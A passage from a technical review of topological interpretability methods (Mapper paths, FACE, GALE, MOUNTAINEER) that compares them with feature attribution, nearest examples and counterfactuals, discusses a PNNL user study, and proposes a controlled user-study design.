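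Another approach compares the overall shapes of the layers. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine, Brown and colleagues, 2023) measures the difference between layers using persistent homology, and separately uses Mapper graphs to see how each layer organises related classes. *TGO-IV* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) applies persistent homology to the token vectors of successive transformer layers. These methods give a numerical distance without matching nodes, but two layers can have the same shape while grouping completely different words. The distance can help find layers where something changes, and the Mapper graphs can then help show which inputs are involved.

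Both approaches depend on a fair comparison, and Mapper's settings make this difficult. When Yan and colleagues used 20 intervals on the final layer of the fine-tuned BERT, three word roles shared a single component. With 50 intervals, one role had separated, and with 80, all three were almost separate. They sometimes take mixed labels as a sign that the model is confused, but here the mixing changed with the number of intervals, while the model and layer stayed the same.

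The choice of ε also affects comparisons between models. In the final layer, ModernBERT's words form one large component and a few medium ones, whereas BERT-base's form several medium ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that ModernBERT may connect ideas across more subjects, but a single large component can also appear because ε is slightly too large for that model's vectors. The suggestion would be more convincing if the difference remained over a range of ε values.

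### The size of the models

The models in these studies are small by current standards. The table gives each model's approximate number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Language | 4.4 million |
| InceptionV1 | Image | 7 million |
| ResNet-18 | Image | 11 million |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Language | 86 million, plus 98 million for its vocabulary |
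| BERT-base | Language | 110 million |
| RoBERTa-base | Language | 125 million |
| ModernBERT-base | Language | 150 million |
| RoBERTa-Large | Language | 355 million |

Yan and colleagues compared four models after the same fine-tuning. The word "from" can mark a physical origin or a person who provides something. BERT-tiny mixed these two uses, which Yan and colleagues attribute to its small size, while RoBERTa-base put them in separate components. BERT-base and DeBERTa instead grouped the second use with possessive words such as "my" and "their".

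By comparison, the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, over 1,000 times as many as RoBERTa-Large. Models like Llama and GPT also use only the words before a token, while BERT and its relatives use the words on both sides. If someone edits the end of a sentence, the vector for an earlier word doesn't change, so many of the edits in a trajectory would have no effect. Yan and colleagues leave these models for future work because both the edits and the prompts would need to change.

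## Comparing path explanations with other interpretability methods

Building a Mapper graph and checking its paths takes a fair amount of work, so a path should offer something that simpler explanations don't. We can compare them by whether they correctly describe what the model does (faithfulness), stay much the same when something unimportant changes, such as a random seed (stability), and help a person do a task better (usefulness).

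An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. A complete list of a network's weights is faithful but useless to almost everyone. The sentence "this looks like other sneakers", repeated for every sneaker, is perfectly stable but conveys very little. Most comparisons in earlier sections concern stability or speed. They include Spannaus and colleagues' comparison with LIME and SHAP, Liu and colleagues' timing of influence functions, and the consistency scores for GPT-4o's explanations. There is less evidence about usefulness, and the most relevant study took place at PNNL.

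### The user study of escape routes

PNNL advertises a "rigorous human subjects study" in which people working with the model and using escape routes were more accurate than either the people or the model alone. Its page includes no numbers or citation. The study is very probably the one in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), which took place at PNNL and tested an algorithm called "Escape Routes". Arendt is a coauthor of that paper, and the government's record of Shaw and Arendt's patent lists it as a related work.

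The algorithm in the study doesn't use Mapper. Each training leaf is a separate node, linked to its nearest neighbours (typically eight) according to the classifier's scores. The program uses these links to build escape routes much as described earlier. The study therefore tests the idea of an escape route, but not the covers, clusters and overlaps in the version that Shaw and Arendt patented.

The participants were 33 PNNL staff members, about half with experience in data analysis or machine learning. In each trial, they saw a leaf and the species that a classifier recommended, decided whether to follow the recommendation, and then learned whether they were right. The classifier was a linear support vector machine that used 14 measurements to sort leaves into ten species, with 71% accuracy.

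Every participant worked under all eight conditions. The leaves appeared either as grey photographs or as "rose charts", which show each measurement as a petal. Participants saw a grid with one column per species, a tree showing the paths, a graph with further links, or no explanation. With 27 main trials per condition, they made 7,128 decisions in total.

A good decision meant following a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. In the comparison that Yang and colleagues quote, the explanations increased the share of good decisions by 0.84 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.11), a large effect by the usual conventions. With photographs, participants made good decisions almost all the time.

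Someone who followed every recommendation would have made 20 good decisions out of 27, or 74%, so people and model together did better than the model alone. But nobody classified leaves without a recommendation, so we can't tell from the study whether the combination beat people working alone. The main result was measured against a baseline of recommendations with no explanation.

Making a good decision is also easier than classifying a leaf correctly, because a participant can reject a wrong species without naming the right one. A participant who followed all 20 correct recommendations and rejected all seven wrong ones would score 100%, even without identifying the species of those seven leaves.

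The paths may have contributed little. With photographs, people made about equally good decisions using the grid, tree and graph, although the grid showed the same leaves without any paths. Most people can't name these species, so the main benefit may have been seeing labelled leaves to compare with the new one. The study didn't include a condition with the plain nearest examples, which would have tested this. With the rose charts, people did moderately better using the tree than the grid, so links may help when the examples are hard to read.

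The study also shows that a more faithful explanation can be less useful. The rose charts displayed exactly the measurements that the classifier used, while the photographs contained details it never received. People still made better decisions with the photographs, by 1.90 standard deviations in the comparison quoted. They could often see that a recommendation was wrong without understanding why the classifier had made it.

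### What each method shows about one shoe

Suppose a user wants an explanation of the classifier's output for the photograph from the first section, which got 0.50 for sneaker and 0.45 for ankle boot. Different methods explain different aspects of that output.

| Method | Question | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which pixels push the prediction towards "ankle boot"? | A heat map over the photograph |
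| Nearest examples | Which training photographs are most similar? | A few labelled photographs |
| Counterfactual | What small change would make the prediction "ankle boot"? | An altered photograph |
| UMAP or t-SNE map | Where is it among all the photographs? | A dot near other dots |
| Mapper path | Which groups of photographs connect it to typical ankle boots? | A series of overlapping groups |

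LIME makes many random changes to the photograph, runs the classifier on each changed version, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The weights of that model are the scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. It averages what each feature adds over all the orders in which the features could be added.

For example, suppose the boot probability is 0.10 without the shoe's height or its white stripe, 0.40 with only the height, 0.20 with only the stripe, and 0.45 with both. Height adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes after the stripe, so its score is the average, 0.275. The stripe adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes after height, so its score is 0.075. The scores add up to 0.35, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.45.

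A Mapper path doesn't provide scores like these. But the scores depend on how a feature is left out, and a common way is to set its pixels to zero. In the clothing images, a white stripe's pixels are already close to zero, so this would change almost nothing, and the stripe would score near zero even if the model confused it with a gap between sandal straps.

Nearest examples take much less computation to find than a path. They may be enough for this shoe, because photographs with similar probabilities probably include both sneakers and boots. A path adds more for a shoe with a sneaker probability of 0.97, because its nearest examples are probably all sneakers.

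A counterfactual can be very faithful and still hard to use. For a logistic regression, the gap between the shoe's raw boot and sneaker scores is log(0.45/0.50) = −0.105. Let *w* be the list of boot weights minus sneaker weights. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the smallest change that makes the two classes equal is

0.105 × *w* / ‖*w*‖².

This spreads a slight change over many pixels, and a person may not notice any difference between the two photographs. The review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes methods meant to give more readable answers. DiCE offers several different counterfactuals, and Growing Spheres looks for a nearby input with a different prediction while limiting how many features change.

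The projection methods UMAP and t-SNE put every photograph on one map. A user could click on dots between the sneakers and boots and find many of the photographs that a path would show. A Mapper graph defines its connections more clearly, because an edge always means shared inputs, whereas users have to judge which dots on a map are close. However, a graph built on a UMAP grid also has the map's distortions. *MOUNTAINEER* displays a projection beside its Mapper graphs and links the two, so users do not have to choose between them.

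### FACE, the closest relative

*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) also provides paths through real data, along with counterfactuals for people who want to change a decision. The nearest counterfactual may describe someone unlike anyone in the data, or someone the person can't realistically become, as when a low-skilled mortgage applicant is told to double their salary.

FACE works in four steps:

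1. Link training inputs that are at most a distance ε apart, leaving out impossible changes such as a person getting younger.
2. Give each link the weight −log *p* × *d*, where *d* is its length and *p* is the estimated density of the data at its midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Mark as targets the inputs in dense regions that the model assigns to the desired class with enough confidence.
4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the target with the lowest total weight.

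(As printed, the algorithm's condition for adding links would connect the impossible changes, so anyone who implements it should follow the text instead.)

Suppose a link of length 1 crosses a sparse region with a density of 0.05, which gives it a weight of 3.00. Two links of length 1 each through a region with a density of 0.5 have a total weight of 1.39, so FACE takes the detour. Adding up weights works here because the weights, unlike Steinhaus distances, don't obey the triangle inequality.

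FACE and stable paths both avoid poorly supported connections. FACE links individual inputs and favors paths with a low total edge weight, while a stable path links clusters and limits how bad its worst edge can be. The escape routes in Yang and colleagues' study are closer to FACE, but they don't account for density.

Poyiadzi and colleagues applied FACE to two handwritten zeros from MNIST, with 8 as the target. They describe a smooth transformation through other zeros until an eight appears, so most of the path shows variety among the zeros. They judged the result by eye and didn't test it with users.

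Later papers are more cautious about what the path means. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) hypothesizes that a counterfactual is achievable when such a path exists. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) says that FACE provides examples, not sequences of actions. The researchers had to apply FACE's changes in random order to compare it with methods that give sequences.

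FACE also has some of Mapper's practical problems. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) warns that a small ε excludes people in sparse regions of the data, including underrepresented groups, much as DBSCAN can discard an unusual shoe as noise. One common implementation stores a value for every pair of inputs, which comes to 3.6 billion values for 60,000 photographs. Users may therefore have to work with a sample, and the path can depend on which inputs it includes.

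### Do paths show the effect of "realistic modifications"?

The first section questioned PNNL's claim that paths explain the effect of realistic modifications, and an invented classifier puts numbers on the problem. Suppose it uses only the darkness of a shoe, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives a boot probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (darkness − 0.5))).

Suppose also that height and darkness always have the same value in the dataset, so taller shoes are darker.

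| Photograph | Height | Darkness | Boot probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the path | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Middle of the path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| End of the path | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| First shoe, made taller | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| First shoe, made darker | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

Shoes get taller along the path as the boot probability rises, but making the first shoe taller doesn't change its boot probability. The path can't show this because the dataset contains no tall, light shoes.

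PNNL's claim is true if replacing one whole photograph with another counts as a modification, but then it only restates the model's prediction for each photograph on the path. The user study doesn't support the claim, because no participant modified a leaf.

The same problem affects FACE, where it could cost people money. If successful loan applicants have both higher incomes and longer credit histories, a path towards them doesn't show whether raising income alone would be enough to get a loan.

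Methods that change the input can separate the effect of a shoe's height from that of its darkness. However, they run the model on unusual inputs, such as shoes with a patch of pixels missing, which a flexible model may treat differently from any real shoe. Path explanations avoid this problem by using existing examples, which is an advantage for studying how the model treats the data it receives.

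### Comparing attribution methods with Mapper

Mapper can also be used alongside feature attribution. LIME and SHAP often produce scores on different scales, so comparing the scores directly isn't very informative. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (Xenopoulos, Nonato and colleagues, 2022) introduced GALE, which instead compares the overall shapes of two sets of scores.

GALE treats each input's list of attribution scores as a point, uses the predicted probability as the lens, and builds a Mapper graph. It works for classifiers with two classes. To compare two graphs, it summarises each as a persistence diagram and calculates the bottleneck distance, which is the largest mismatch that remains when the features of the two diagrams are matched as well as possible.

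One experiment used 20 artificial datasets in which an input belonged to class 1 if any of its five features was zero. Xenopoulos and colleagues ran three attribution methods, each with five baselines (the reference values that stand for a missing feature). Zero is a bad baseline for these data because it is the value that determines the class. The three sets of scores with that baseline were clearly the furthest from the others, so GALE detected the known problem. But GALE detects only disagreement between sets of scores, so if most of the baselines had shared the flaw, a good one would have looked like the outlier.

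They also compared LIME with SHAP on 14 datasets. The distance between the two was 0.00 or 0.01 on 12 datasets and at most 0.12 on the others. The distances from both methods to an explainable boosting machine, a model whose structure directly gives each feature's contribution, were as high as 0.45. These distances partly reflect a difference between classifiers, because LIME and SHAP were explaining a neural network rather than the boosting machine.

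Two methods can also have a distance of zero and still assign different importance to the features. If one method gave height the scores that another gave darkness, and vice versa, the distances between points would be the same for both methods, so they would produce the same Mapper graph.

In another test, Xenopoulos and colleagues ran LIME 30 times on each of eight datasets. Mapper settings chosen for stability gave more consistent graphs than fixed settings on four datasets, equally consistent ones on two, and less consistent ones on two. On the diabetes data, the stability-based settings also reduced the average number of disconnected pieces from 36.4 to 4.3. A stable graph is convenient for comparing methods, but it could hide contradictory scores that LIME gives the same person in different runs.

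The most practical result is a way to choose how many features LIME should include. On artificial data in which four features mattered, the graphs were identical for four, five and six features but different for two and three. The method therefore found the right number, though only on one simple dataset.

### What MOUNTAINEER found

*MOUNTAINEER* turns GALE into an interactive tool. Its first case study uses 9,871 credit applications to compare seven attribution methods on a neural network that predicts whether applicants will repay. Five methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, gave graphs shaped like a line and identified the same four features as most important. The other two, Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad, gave graphs with loops.

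The loops separated people with a recent credit inquiry from people without one. According to the two gradient methods, the time since the last inquiry mattered a great deal when it was short and hardly at all otherwise. Earlier theoretical work showed that the other five methods approximate the gradient multiplied by the input. If the data weren't rescaled, a very recent inquiry has a value near zero, so this product is near zero too, however strongly the model responds, which is much the same problem as with the white stripe.

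The second case study compares six models that predict whether New Yorkers have a job. One branch of a graph contained young people with cognitive difficulties, all of whom the model labelled unemployed, so the researchers checked everyone in the test data with a cognitive difficulty. About 400 of these 2,745 people had jobs, and the six models wrongly labelled between 74% and about 95% of them unemployed.

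This is a serious finding for anyone planning to use such a model. A table of errors by disability would also have shown it, but someone would have had to think of making one, and here the graph gave a reason to. Comparing other groups with equally low employment would help show whether the errors are specific to disability or whether the models miss most workers in any such group.

Three experts in explainability watched a guided demonstration of the tool and gave mostly positive feedback. One thought reaching the same insights without it would take a lot of time and manual experimentation. Another, who mainly works with SHAP, saw limited use for the tool in their own routine. Nobody measured whether the experts could complete a task faster or more accurately with it.

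### Can topology explain what a model does?

*Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) argues that topology can answer questions that are hard to answer with mechanistic explanations. A mechanistic explanation divides a network into components and describes what they do. In a very large network, each component may depend on so many others that this becomes impractical. A topological explanation uses an overall pattern, such as how the data or the network's parts are connected.

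Rabiza's simplest example, taken from Olah, is a network that must separate two classes of points on a line. Class A lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and class B on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A single hidden unit with a steadily rising response keeps the points in order, so A stays between the two halves of B and no single cut-off can separate them. Two hidden units are enough, with one switching on near −1/2 and the other near 1/2. The one-unit network fails for a mathematical reason, which listing its weights would not make clearer.

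To count as an explanation in this sense, a topological property must make a difference to the outcome. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm but doesn't explain it, because forcing the needle up wouldn't prevent the storm. Rabiza concludes that Spannaus and colleagues' Mapper graph of discussion-group messages fails this test. Nobody changed the clusters to see whether the predictions would change, and the graph only summarises what the model has already done. Rabiza, who advocates topological explanation, therefore regards such a graph as a candidate explanation at most.

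Critics who favour mechanisms can go further and object that structure of this kind doesn't determine what the model computes. The invented shoe classifier responds to darkness, but a second classifier that used only height would give every photograph in that dataset the same probability. With the same settings, both would have the same Mapper graph and the same paths. A graph built from the outputs can't distinguish them, though a graph of the hidden layers might.

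Rabiza answers that different questions need different kinds of explanation. That seems right for some uses of Mapper. If several unrelated models all confuse the same low-cut boots, the details of any one model may matter less than how the photographs overlap. But this explanation also needs testing, for example by removing the in-between shoes from the training data, retraining the models, and checking whether they still confuse the remaining boots.

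An experiment by Gabrielsson and Carlsson, which Rabiza describes, provides stronger evidence. They had found that the first-layer filters of image classifiers tend to form a circle. When they fixed a network's filters in an ideal version of this pattern, the network recognised digits from an unfamiliar dataset better than networks with random or freely learned filters. Fixing the filters is a real intervention, but a critic could still say that the filters are part of the mechanism and the circle merely describes them.

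### A fair test

This evidence does not show whether a Mapper path helps people understand a classifier better than a few similar photographs would. Researchers could test this with a classifier whose behaviour they already know. For example, they could add a small bright patch to most of the ankle boot photographs in the training set, train the model, and then edit new photographs to confirm that it relies on the patch.

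Participants would study an explanation for a fixed time, then predict how the model would classify edited photographs, such as a boot without its patch or a sneaker with a higher top. Their predictions would be compared with the model's actual outputs. This would test faithfulness and usefulness together, because a person can do well only by learning something true about the model.

| Group | What the participants see | Purpose |
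|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The model's predictions only | Shows what people can guess |
| Nearest examples | The most similar training photographs | The main baseline |
| Mapper path | Photographs from a stable path | The method under test |
| Shuffled path | The same photographs in random order | Shows whether the order matters |
| Feature attribution | Heat maps from LIME or SHAP | The most familiar alternative |
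| The true rule | A sentence about the patch | Shows whether the task is possible |

The last group follows Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), who included an "oracle" explanation in a user study of saliency maps. If people who know the rule do no better than those who see only predictions, the task is at fault.

Each person should use only one explanation method, because anyone who notices the patch with one will remember it when using the next. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a study with this design that compared several explanation methods among 286 people. A study with two groups of 143 would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Six groups of that size would require about 860 people.

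The main result should be how accurate the predictions are, not how much people like the explanation. Xenopoulos and colleagues cite surveys in which hundreds of non-technical users preferred examples and LIME, but Im and colleagues object that studies often measure perceived usefulness without checking it against performance. Yang and colleagues' results support this objection. Most of their participants preferred the grid with rose charts but made better decisions with the tree.

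The participants shouldn't receive feedback during the test, or they could learn the rule from their mistakes. The researchers should choose the Mapper settings and the ends of the paths in advance. They should also repeat the experiment with other planted rules, including one that changes gradually, since a path may suit some rules better than others. If the path group does better than the nearest-examples group but not the shuffled group, the benefit comes from which photographs the method selects, and showing them in no particular order would work just as well.
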